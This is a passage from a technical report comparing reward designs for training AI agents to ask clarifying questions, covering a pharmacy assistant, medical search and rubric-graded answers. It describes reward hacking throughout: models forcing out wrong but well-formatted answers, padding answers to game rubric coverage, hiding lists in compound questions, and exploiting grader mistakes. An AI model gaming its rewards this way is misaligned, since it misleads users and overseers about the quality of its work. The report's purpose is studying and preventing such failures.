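The trained 7B model stopped too early on 5.6% of the turns where it should have asked a question, up from 2.5% before training. Some increase was likely, since the untrained model hardly ever stopped. In the 32B model, premature stops fell from 8.5% to 6.7%.

The stored conversations average nearly three turns that call for a question. At an error rate of 5.6% per turn, about 15% of conversations would end before the pharmacist in the log stopped asking, if the errors were independent.

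These figures are not enough to determine the threshold, because a model can stop too early either because its threshold is low or because it misjudges what is missing. The run without the content score is a rough comparison. Its reward function gives 2 for a well-formed correct decision of either kind, so its threshold is exactly one half.

| Model and reward | Rightly continued | Rightly stopped |
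|---|---|---|
| 7B, full reward | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 7B, without the content score | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 32B, full reward | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 32B, without the content score | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Without the content score, both models continued slightly more often when they should have, as expected if the threshold for stopping were higher. But the 32B model also stopped more often when it should have, which a higher threshold can't explain. The differences are small, and the accuracies provide little evidence that the reward itself causes premature stopping.

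### Paying for format only when the answer is right

Learn-to-Ask pays its format bonus only for a correct decision. A medical search agent shows what can happen without such a gate.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, trained an agent to answer difficult medical questions by searching the web and reading pages. Each question has one correct answer, and finding it often takes dozens of searches. They started from a 30-billion-parameter model, taught it to search by supervised fine-tuning, then trained it using GRPO with eight attempts per question.

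One of the two rewards they compared added a format score to the correctness score, whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily during training, while correctness went up and down without a clear trend. They explain that models under such rewards learn to force out an answer before they run out of context window, the amount of text they can process at once, because even a wrong answer earns the format reward. The chemistry agent trained on recall had the opposite problem and almost never answered.

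The other reward pays for format only when the answer is correct:

| Answer | Correct format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 1.0 |
| Correct | No | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Either | 0 |

With this reward, correctness rose steadily and the format score rose with it.

Lin and colleagues write that the ungated format reward caused trouble even when it was "only a small fraction of the total reward", but they don't give its weight. GRPO's normalization may explain why a small weight didn't help, because the format score's weight cancels out when correctness doesn't vary within a group. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, four of them have the correct format, and format is worth 0.1. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Four correct and four wrong answers would get the same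 advantages if only correctness counted.

This could happen often on hard questions. If the agent answers a question correctly one time in ten, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time. The gate then gives them all zero, so the group provides no signal from the reward. If the format reward were given regardless of correctness, the group would still train the agent to follow the format, even though every answer was wrong.

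The same could happen in the pharmacy. If the untrained 7B model's chance of stopping were 15.5% on every turn that called for a stop, all five messages in a group would wrongly ask a question 43% of the time. An ungated format term would then reward the messages with exactly one question, even though the agent shouldn't have asked any. Learn-to-Ask's gate gives all five a reward of zero. Wei and colleagues kept this gate in all their ablations, so they didn't test its effect.

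Even with the gate, the agent still has a reason to guess. In *QuarkMedSearch*, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected reward. Discouraging guesses would require a wrong answer to earn less than no answer. Lin and colleagues compare the two rewards only by their training curves, so the gate's effect on the agent's final test scores is unknown.

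Other work supports the same remedy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that collected format points while failing the problem, and recommends multiplying the format score by correctness instead of adding it. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model looks up evidence before judging long answers, and it earns a reward for tool use only when its final judgment is correct. This gated reward worked better than an ungated one, which made the model search too much, and better than rewarding correct judgments alone, which made it search too little.

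If an agent earns the format reward only when its answer is correct, one that is nearly always wrong gets almost no training in format. This mattered less for *QuarkMedSearch* because supervised fine-tuning had already taught its agent the basic format for calling tools.

### Why a gated bonus differs from a gated penalty

For messages with one question, two questions, or more than two, Learn-to-Ask's format term could be either a bonus of 1, 0.5 or 0 or a deduction of 0, 0.5 or 1. If every message in a GRPO group receives the term, the choice doesn't affect any message's advantage. Each reward is 1 point lower with the deduction than with the bonus, so the group's average is also 1 point lower and the standard deviation is the same.

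Gating breaks this equivalence because messages with the wrong decision receive neither the bonus nor the deduction. Switching from one to the other then lowers the rewards of correct decisions by 1 and leaves those of wrong decisions unchanged. Here is a group of five on a turn that calls for a question:

| Message | Reward with gated bonus | Advantage | Reward with gated penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
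| One question that hits | 4 | +1.18 | 3 | +1.37 |
| Ten questions, including a hit | 3 | +0.44 | 2 | +0.39 |
| One relevant question that misses | 3 | +0.44 | 2 | +0.39 |
| One irrelevant question | 2 | −0.29 | 1 | −0.59 |
| The stop token | 0 | −1.77 | 0 | −1.57 |

The gated bonus puts more pressure on the agent to make the right decision and less to ask a good question. At c = 0.5, it also raises the stopping threshold from 2/5 to 3/7, while a gated penalty leaves the threshold at 2/5 because a single question and a bare stop token both avoid the deduction.

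An agent can also avoid a gated penalty by making the wrong decision. If it rightly continues but asks ten irrelevant questions, it earns 1 for the decision and loses 1 for format, so it does no better than if it had wrongly stopped. With a larger deduction, wrongly stopping would earn more. A gated penalty would have the same effect as the bonus only if the designers also raised the reward for a correct decision from 1 to 2.

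## Charging for needless items instead of counting them

Learn-to-Ask's format term depends only on how many questions a message contains, so a third question costs the same whether it asks about a missing fact or about pets. A reward could instead fall only when a question hits nothing. (The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.)

The deduction has to apply to each useless question, not to the message as a whole. The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026), which trains models to ask for missing information, deducts 0.8 if a message covers none of the missing items. It gives 0.8 for covering some and 1 for covering all, regardless of how many useless questions the message includes. If several facts are missing and each question has a 0.13 probability of covering one, a message with one question earns −0.59 on average, and a message with ten independent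 questions earns about +0.40. Without the deduction, the gap would be half as large, so the deduction makes long lists more attractive.

F1 does apply to each question. If a message asks n questions, h of them hit different targets, and the target set has T items, then precision is h/n, recall is h/T, and

F1 = 2h / (n + T)

Every question adds 1 to the denominator, but only a hit adds 2 to the numerator. For the customer with the cough, whose missing facts are fever, phlegm and duration, F1 and Learn-to-Ask's reward (with β = 2) compare as follows:

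| Message | F1 | Learn-to-Ask reward |
|---|---|---|
| One correct question | 2/(1 + 3) = 0.50 | 4 |
| Three correct questions | 6/(3 + 3) = 1.00 | 3 |
| Ten questions, including all three | 6/(10 + 3) = 0.46 | 3 |

Both rewards score the list of ten lower than the single question. They differ on the three correct questions, which get the highest possible F1 but score no higher than the list of ten under Learn-to-Ask. A strict one-question rule forbids asking all three together.

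When three facts are missing, F1 gives 1.00 to a message that asks for all three but only 0.50 to a message that asks for just one. An agent trained on F1 would learn to ask for everything at once, even if customers preferred one question at a time. Precision alone would score both messages at 1.00, but then no strategy would score higher than asking only the question the agent was surest of.

### When an extra question still pays

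Suppose the next question has probability p of hitting a new target. Adding it changes the expected F1 from 2h/(n + T) to 2(h + p)/(n + 1 + T), which is an improvement if p is more than half the current F1. After one certain hit on the three missing facts, a second question raises the expected F1 if its chance of a new hit is above 25%. After two certain hits, a third question needs a chance above 40%.

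Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by including every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. The threshold therefore never exceeds 50%, and it is lower for worse classifiers.

Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no idea which items are valid maximizes its expected F1 by listing all of them. For example, an assistant that can't tell which three of its 23 possible questions would hit has an expected F1 of 0.07 with one question, 0.20 with ten and 0.23 with all 23. Each question hits with probability 0.13, like those of Wei and colleagues' untrained model, so an F1 reward might still teach a weak agent to write long lists. But the chemistry agents that Dariani and colleagues trained on F1 kept their number of calls close to the number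 in the reference chains.

Weighting recall more heavily reduces the penalty for extra questions. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) gives the highest possible threshold as 1/(1 + β²), which is 50% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 2. At β = 2, a question with a 25% chance of covering a needed item always raises the expected score.

### Rubrics as target sets

The most detailed test of a precision term used long answers to medical questions. Developers often grade such answers with a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A criterion might require the answer to list three symptoms or recommend seeing a doctor. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

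In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a public collection. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require something to be absent carried 8.6%, which is close to a pure coverage reward. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading.

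They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these rubrics, then had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

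The training grader in this run already agreed with the stronger models on 92% of criteria, so a better grader would not have prevented this. Rewarding only the share of statements that are true would also do little to discourage padding. As the model met more of the criteria asking for content, it made more false claims, mainly because it made more claims overall. The share of its claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria it met.

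Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. They suggest testing the explanation by reweighting the criteria or adding ones that target undesirable content.

### How FORK scores an answer

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried both of these changes and compared them with a reward of their own, called FORK, which adds precision to rubric coverage. It works like this:

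1. A grader model decides which criteria the answer meets. Their weighted share is the recall.
2. The same model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions.
3. For each criterion the answer meets, the grader lists the units that contribute to it. Every criterion has one credit to give, which these units share equally. A unit that serves several criteria collects credit from each.
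4. The grader looks at the credits and sets a threshold for this particular answer. Units that reach it count as necessary, although the grader's instructions also tell it to strike out later units that merely repeat earlier ones.
5. In a separate step, the grader judges whether each unit is factually correct.
6. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the F-score of precision and recall.

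Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the answer should explain that allergies can cause a cough, name an antihistamine, and recommend seeing a doctor if the cough persists. In an eight-sentence answer, the first sentence meets the first criterion, the second meets the second, the next four all recommend a doctor in different words, and the last two recount the history of antihistamines. The first two sentences get a credit of 1 each, the four about the doctor get 0.25 each, and the two about history get 0.

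With a threshold of 0.25, six sentences qualify, and removing repeats leaves three. If everything is correct, precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.55. Cutting the answer to those three sentences would raise F1 to 1. These scores depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, none of the four sentences about the doctor would count as necessary, not even the first.

### Results on medical questions

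Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub with each of several rewards. A different model, GPT-5.4, then graded the answers to the test prompts. It also compared them with the untrained model's answers, without seeing the rubric:

| Reward in training | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
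| Coverage alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage, with more weight on absence | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Coverage, with new criteria at every step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| F1, with necessity judged directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

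Rewarding coverage alone raised recall by 13 points, but almost halved precision and made the answers nearly four times as long. Answers in training were limited to 2,000 tokens, roughly 9,000 characters of English, so the model may often have kept writing until it reached the limit. In one published example, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing. The model answers, signs off with "Stay well!" and its own name, and then starts over several times, each time with a more detailed version.

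FORK kept about three quarters of the gain in recall with answers well under half as long. At β = 1.25, the model matched the recall of the one trained on coverage alone (35.8), with a precision of 49.0 and answers about half the length. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the judge preferred the FORK model (β = 1) to the untrained model 74.1% of the time, but preferred the coverage-only model to the untrained one just 7.1% of the time.

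The preference figures need some caution because every judge was a language model. The judging prompt, from Mahmoud and colleagues, also favours FORK because it includes a conciseness score and an instruction to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. However, FORK's share was even higher, at 84.8%, under a different judging prompt.

Under a much simpler reward, the grader compared each answer with one from the untrained model and rewarded the better one overall. The resulting model was preferred almost as often as FORK's, but its recall rose by only about 5 points, so FORK's main advantage is that it preserves coverage.

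The problem was milder on science questions, where the judge preferred the model trained on coverage alone 38.6% of the time and the FORK model (β = 1.25) 61.5% of the time.

### Why simpler changes to the reward failed

The two general criteria in the table require every part of the answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. They address the problem directly, yet the model trained with them still wrote 8,457 characters on average. One likely reason is that they make up a small share of the reward. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined had about 26 criteria each, so two more would account for about 7% of the total if all the weights were equal.

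The other likely reason is that the criteria are all-or-nothing. An answer with one needless sentence fails the first criterion, and a hundred more don't lower its score further. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group fail that criterion, it also gives the shortest no advantage over the rest. Increasing the weight of existing criteria about absence doesn't fix this. Learn-to-Ask's penalty likewise stops growing after the third question. FORK's precision, by contrast, falls a little with every needless sentence.

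Averaging precision and recall, instead of taking their harmonic mean (F1), produced a model with a precision of 55.3 but a recall of only 26.2. Under an average, high precision can make up for poor coverage. A single perfect sentence that meets 5% of the rubric has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, for an average of 0.53. An answer with FORK's typical precision of 0.53 and recall of 0.33 averages 0.43. F1 reverses the order, giving the single sentence 0.10 and the fuller answer 0.40. The trained model moved toward the single-sentence extreme but didn't reach it.

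At β = 2, the reward weighted recall too heavily. Precision was 43.6, lower than before training, and recall was 35.5, no higher than at β = 1.25. For an answer with FORK's typical precision and recall, adding 10% padding lowers the reward by 3.7% at β = 1 but by only 1.3% at β = 2. There was also little recall left to gain, since even rewarding coverage alone had raised it to only 35.7.

### Judging what is needless

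Penalizing only needless questions requires judging which ones are needless, which is harder than counting them. Before training, Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate graders on 40 answers from the untrained model and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. For the grader they chose, the correlation was 0.85 on which answer was better overall, 0.72 on whether criteria were met and 0.70 on factual correctness, but only 0.53 on whether a unit was necessary. No candidate scored above 0.58 on necessity.

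This is why FORK derives necessity from credits instead of asking the grader directly. In the table, the judge preferred the trained model 44.0% of the time when necessity was judged directly, compared with 68.0% for FORK. In another test, Ryu and colleagues deleted units from 40 answers, starting with the units each method labeled unnecessary. Recall hardly fell with the credit method until 40% of the units were gone, but it declined steadily with direct judgments.

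The credit method still depends on the grader to match units to criteria and to set the threshold. The grader's thresholds had a correlation of 0.76 with those of the stronger models, but the comparison didn't cover how it matched units to criteria.

Agreement measured before training can also overstate how reliable a grader will be, because the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weaker grader and tracked the criteria for which the model newly gained credit. The share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. FORK seems to have avoided the worst of this, since GPT-5.4, which played no part in the training, also found higher precision.

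A pharmacy assistant's messages would be easier to grade than a medical essay because they are short and each question either asks about a missing fact or doesn't. Learn-to-Ask's grader already compares the message with the target set, so it would only need to judge each question separately instead of the message as a whole.

### Valid questions that the expert never asked

A precision term penalizes every item outside the target set as needless, so it requires a more complete set than an any-hit reward does. Learn-to-Ask's target sets contain only what one pharmacist happened to collect, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some valid lines of inquiry never appear in their data.

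Suppose the assistant asks about fever, phlegm and duration, and also whether the customer takes medicine for high blood pressure, which makes some decongestants unsafe. If the pharmacist in the log never asked that last question, F1 drops from 1.00 to 0.86, just as it would for a question about pets. Late in a conversation, when only one fact is missing, the same extra question lowers F1 from 1.00 to 0.67. It would not lower Learn-to-Ask's content score.

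Learn-to-Ask's filter for generic facts makes this worse. Removing allergies and pregnancy from the target sets would make F1 count questions about them as mistakes, even though those questions matter for safety.

FORK has the same limitation, because a sentence that serves no criterion gets no credit and can never count as necessary. It did not visibly harm safety on the medical prompts, where the judge's average safety score rose from 5.46 for the untrained model to 6.06. But those rubrics are long, and safety disclaimers alone make up 8.4% of their weight. A target set with three facts and no safety questions protects safety much less.

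Zhang and colleagues, who trained search agents on F1, measured how incomplete sets of accepted answers can be. They ran five search models 16 times each on 49,938 questions, most of which had a single accepted answer, and used four other models to check the evidence for new answers. They found further valid answers to 19% of the questions overall and 27.6% of those in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several steps of research. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 new answers.

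They added these answers to the target sets before training. Their 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 48.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 44.4 for a model trained on the same questions with only the original answers. The two models used different prompts, so the larger target sets may not account for the whole gain.

Another approach is to give partial credit to valid but unlisted items. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe videos. Their grader splits each caption into claims, checks them against the video, and matches the true ones to a reference caption. For precision, a true claim counts as 1 if it matches the reference and 0.5 if it doesn't, and a false claim counts as 0.

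Unlisted claims can also raise recall, but only up to a limit. Suppose the reference contains ten claims and the caption matches six, for a recall of 0.60. Without the limit, adding 40 true but unlisted claims at half credit each would raise recall to (6 + 20)/(10 + 20) = 0.87, even though the caption still misses four reference claims. Gao and colleagues found that without a limit, their model padded its captions with correct but redundant details. They therefore cap the number of unlisted claims that count at the number of reference claims the caption missed. In the example, the cap is four, so recall can't exceed 0.67 however many details the model adds. They also kept a separate penalty on length.

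In the pharmacy, half credit would raise the score of the message with the blood-pressure question from 0.86 to 0.93, while a message with the question about pets would still score 0.86. The two kinds of question are hard to tell apart because a pharmacy log, unlike a video used to check a caption, doesn't show whether a question that nobody asked would have been useful. Wei and colleagues suggest that a reward model with broader medical knowledge could score such questions, but they leave that for future work.

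## What a one-question rule misses, and what it costs

A rule that counts questions depends on what the grader treats as one question. "Do you have a fever, phlegm or chest pain?" contains a single question mark but asks about three facts. If Learn-to-Ask's grader counts it as one question, it earns the full format bonus and has three chances of a hit. (The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.)

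At the untrained 7B model's rates of hits and relevant misses, a question about one fact earns 3.00 on average. Ten separate questions can't earn more than 3, but the same ten items joined into one sentence would earn 3.75, assuming they hit independently.

Wei and colleagues don't report an agent that joined items in this way, but their averages couldn't reveal one, because its format score and good-hit rate would both be high. If an agent put four items in each sentence and each item had the untrained hit rate of 0.13, its good-hit rate would be 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the trained 7B model reached. That model's high format score rules out lists of separate questions as the explanation, but not compound questions.

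### Lists inside a single question

ModelScope's tutorial for AgentJet, its training toolkit, shows a model's replies to a user bitten by a midge. Before training, the model wrote a long, garbled sentence about bacterial dermatitis and azelaic acid cream. Halfway through, the sentence included a question about whether itchy bumps had appeared soon after the bite, and one of the answer options contained the string "fkknore". After training, the model's question began "Has itching or reddening appeared around this bite site recently without healing".

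That sentence is a question about itching, redness and healing that also mentions scratching. One of its answer options is "Yes indeed worse every evening", and the other mentions pain, swelling and spots that persist the next day. A user whose bite is red but doesn't itch, and is no worse in the evening, has no suitable option. A user who answers only "yes" hasn't told the assistant which symptom they have.

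ModelScope describes this question as more precise and informative than the earlier ones. It probably is, but the English is poor. Neither of the tutorial's two scores measures fluency, although the grader is supposed to mark down ambiguous questions. The garbling was there from the start, so training didn't cause it. One example can't show whether training taught the model to join symptoms.

Answer options make it especially easy to hide a list inside one question. Learn-to-Ask's main prompt reasonably asks for two or three options, since picking one is easier than typing a reply. But an agent could also ask "Which of these do you have?" and list ten symptoms, which would still count as one question.

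### Broad questions

A question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" asks for every missing fact at once. The tutorial discourages such generic questions by giving them a content score of 0.1. That score doesn't discourage compound questions such as one about "itching or reddening", which is specific to the complaint.

Broad questions could also exploit rewards that measure information instead of counting hits. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a message according to how much the user's reply changes what the agent does next. It computes the log probability of the agent's next message with the reply in the conversation, then with the placeholder "No information found." in its place. The reward is the difference between the two, averaged over the tokens of that next message. A vague question might draw a long reply that greatly changes the next message without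 supplying what the task requires.

Kong and colleagues combine this reward with one for completing the task. A "gate" gives the information reward more weight when all attempts at a task turn out equally well or badly, and less when their results differ. To look for the exploit, they labelled questions as targeted if they asked for at least one item on a predefined list, such as an order number, and as generic if they were broad openers such as "Could you tell me more?". They then compared agents trained with and without the gate:

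| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Correlation of reward with response length | 0.16 | 0.35 |
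| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. With the gate, generic questions still earned more than half as much as targeted ones, so the incentive to ask them was weaker but remained. The shares in the first two rows also depend on how often each agent asked each kind of question, which Kong and colleagues don't report.

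Their test can't detect the shotgun effect because it counts a message as targeted whether the message asks for one listed item or five.

Broad questions can be useful too. They give people room to volunteer details, as the customer with the cough did with the colour of the phlegm, and they can bring up something outside the target set.

### Stacked questions without a coverage reward

Models can learn to ask several questions at once even when the reward doesn't refer to a target set. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to people in mental health counselling. The reward came from a second model, which they had trained to predict which replies clinical psychologists would prefer.

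Every five training steps, a language model read 32 replies with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward seemed to favour. It could add one penalty at a time to a running list. A judge then checked every new reply against the list, and each habit it found lowered the reply's score by 0.5. Penalties for habits that had disappeared were dropped.

The fifth penalty, added at step 37, was for "Stacked multi-part questions", meaning two or more distinct questions in one reply. Another, added at step 97, was for giving the person a menu of labelled options to choose from. Both faults reappeared in a separate run, in which the model held multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient.

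This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions to the model that proposed penalties listed stacking multiple questions as a typical fault. The model still had to find examples in at least two groups of replies, so the habit was real, but an observer without those instructions might not have singled it out.

With all the penalties in place, the model scored 3.84 out of 6 on a counselling benchmark late in training, against 3.39 without them. There were 20 penalties by the end, so the contribution of the one for stacked questions is unknown. That penalty is also the same size whether a reply asks two questions or ten.

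When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the faults they had found, the new run produced mostly different faults. A fixed rule against compound questions might likewise lead an agent to another way of asking for more. Updating the penalties during training can catch this change, but only after it has started to appear in the agent's replies.

### How many messages three facts take

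A one-question rule makes the customer go through extra rounds of messages when the missing facts don't depend on one another. For example, the assistant can ask about fever, phlegm and duration together, because the answer to one doesn't change what it should ask about the other two.

Other questions make sense only after an earlier answer. *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents 310 tasks in which an agent has to question someone to find out what they want. In one, a customer orders a pizza and garlic bread. The agent can ask about the type of bread at any point, but it should ask about the sauce only after the customer has chosen pepperoni, because the breakfast pizza doesn't come with a choice of sauce.

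For three facts, the assistant has to send this many messages:

| How the facts are related | One question per message | Several allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, phlegm and duration, all independent | 3 | 1 |
| Fever, temperature if there is a fever, and phlegm | 3, or 2 without a fever | 2, or 1 without a fever |
| Each answer determines the next question | 3 | 3 |

Careful wording can sometimes save a message in the second case, as in "Do you have a fever, and if so, what is your temperature?" This gets harder as the branches multiply. If each question has two possible answers, each leading to a different question, covering every branch of a three-step chain in advance takes seven questions, four of which are irrelevant to any given customer.

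Missing details often seem to be independent of each other. In 166 of the 310 tasks that Gan and colleagues wrote, all the missing details follow directly from the person's opening request, so an agent could ask for them together. But the tasks are invented, and many are set in fictional game worlds.

### Several questions per turn, tested

No published experiment appears to have had people use both an assistant that asks one question per turn and one that asks several. Of the nearest studies, *Is That Clear?* (2026) gave people everyday decisions to make with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions first or asked none, and *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) measured how many questions people would answer about a product. They answered 11.4 on average, and half said they would answer between six and ten. These participants were paid and recruited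 online, so they may have been more patient than a customer seeking help for a cough.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, includes a "best-practice" example in which the assistant asks one concrete question and waits for the reply. The benchmark's prompt also discourages listing every possible meaning first. In that example, the assistant only needs to know which city the user has in mind, so a second question is unnecessary.

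Tests with simulated answers are more informative. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a set of problems from logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Except in the general-knowledge game, each problem leaves out a known number of facts that together determine the answer. In one experiment, the researchers varied how many turns a model had and how many questions it could ask per turn.

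In the logic and gene-regulation problems, models often obtained more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, presumably because each answer helped them choose the next question. The opposite happened in the mathematics problems, where models restricted to one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

Asking people about one fact at a time carries the same risk, since the agent must decide whether to continue before each question. Learn-to-Ask's trained 7B model has a 5.6% rate of premature stops. At that rate, and assuming independent errors, an agent would stop before asking about all three facts in 16% of conversations if it asked about them one at a time, compared with 6% if it asked about all three together.

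The order of questions matters too. Huang and colleagues, whose problems are taken from clinical guidelines, give the example of a patient with arm pain. If the pain is worst in the hand, the next question is whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If it is in the forearm, the next question is about redness. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they collected every fact they needed. A model that asks its questions in a batch ignores this order.

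These experiments don't measure the burden on a person, because a computer program or a language model supplied the answers. Huang and colleagues also treat every question as equally burdensome. A simulated user can also hide the advantage of asking several questions at once. The standard simulated customer in *ClarQ-LLM* gives one piece of information per reply, so an agent that asks for three gets only one. Gan and colleagues also made a version that answers everything it can.

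### CLARITI: one batch of questions before the work starts

In software development, someone who reports a bug may take a day to reply, so a programmer would rather ask for everything at once. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to write a single batch of questions about an incomplete bug report. GPT-5, which could see the complete report, played the user and answered the questions. A separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug, and it succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

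CLARITI's training reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report
- the share that aren't generic or similar to other questions
- the share that the user could answer, judging by the complete report
- the average importance of the type of information requested

Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated importance from 700 attempts at incomplete reports and found that error messages mattered most. The grader works through the scores in order and gives no reward to a batch that fails any stage.

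All four scores are averages over the questions, so a useless question lowers the reward, but another good one doesn't raise it. The agent can ask questions in batches, but it earns nothing extra for coverage, and one safe question about the error message could score as high as any batch.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
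| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 percentage points amounts to three bugs out of 250. Removing the score for answerable questions lowered its success rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions.

The model averaged 1.5 questions after supervised fine-tuning and 3.0 after reinforcement learning, so it didn't settle on asking a single safe question. The pass marks may have contributed. A batch passes the first stage if at least half its questions aren't redundant. If each question independently has a 70% chance of not being redundant, a single question passes 70% of the time and a batch of four passes 92%.

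Counting questions may also understate the difference in effort. In one numbered question, GPT-5 Nano asked for the whole build process, including the commands, the use of a Makefile, the sequence of file conversions and any custom scripts. For the same bug, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a reproducible example and the software versions.

### CIGAsk: paying for answers that help

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward an agent for each question whose answer makes the correct final answer more probable. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model as a yardstick. For each clarifying turn, the information gain is

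IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

The turn earns 0.3 times this gain, which they limit to between −0.5 and 2. A reply that doubles the probability of the correct answer therefore earns about 0.21. The agent's final answer earns its F1 score, computed over the words it shares with the correct answer. A last term depends on whether the original question was ambiguous:

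| Original question | Agent asked at least once | Agent didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This term is the same for one clarifying turn as for three, and the reward has no penalty for extra questions within a message. Other parts of the setup discourage them. The prompt tells the agent to ask one question, and the simulated user is instructed to reveal only the one detail requested, in under 20 words, and to push back on vague questions. A real user might answer a list of five questions in full, in which case this reward would favor sending the list.

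On questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795. It scored 0.744 without the information gain, 0.736 without the ambiguity term and 0.683 without either. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones.

That second figure matters more than it seems, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about 61% of the questions that drew a request for clarification were already clear. A version that Li and colleagues built on Google's Gemma-2-9B asked about 81% of ambiguous questions and just 3% of clear ones, which lowers that share to about 17%. Both versions used the same penalty of 0.3, so the reward alone doesn't determine how often an agent asks for clarification unnecessarily.

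### ProMed: paying for facts learned

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMed*, train a model to question a patient before it answers a medical question. Each case comes with a full list of facts about the patient. After every reply, the model writes down what it now understands, and a checker marks which facts this summary contains. A question earns the combined weight of the facts that are new:

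reward for a question = sum of the weights of facts known after the reply − sum of the weights of facts known before it

The weights come from Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among members of a team. A fact's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the log probability of the correct answer when added to a random subset of the other facts. This method gives credit to symptoms that reveal little alone but together determine the diagnosis.

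Adding up the rewards over a conversation cancels everything except the first and last summaries, so the total is the weight of the facts the model has gained, whether it asked for them in one message or ten. The total is therefore a form of recall, and needless questions don't reduce it.

The weights also favour breadth. Ding and colleagues convert Shapley values to weights with a softmax, which gives even useless facts a positive weight. Suppose one fact out of ten has a value of 1 and the other nine have a value of 0. The useful fact gets a weight of 0.23, and the nine useless ones together get 0.77.

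Training discourages needless questions to some extent. Ding and colleagues reward each message separately and compare its reward with the average over all tokens in the group, so a message that gives the model no new information falls below average and becomes less likely. But every token in a message gets the same credit. If the simulated patient answers everything, a useless question gets more credit in a message with two good ones than on its own, and the tokens of three good questions get more credit in one message than in separate messages. The formulas therefore seem to encourage batching questions, although no published test of ProMed measures this effect.

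ProMed's final answers were 6.29% better on average than those of the best earlier methods, and 54.45% better than answers given without asking any questions.

### Final answers as a measure of questioning

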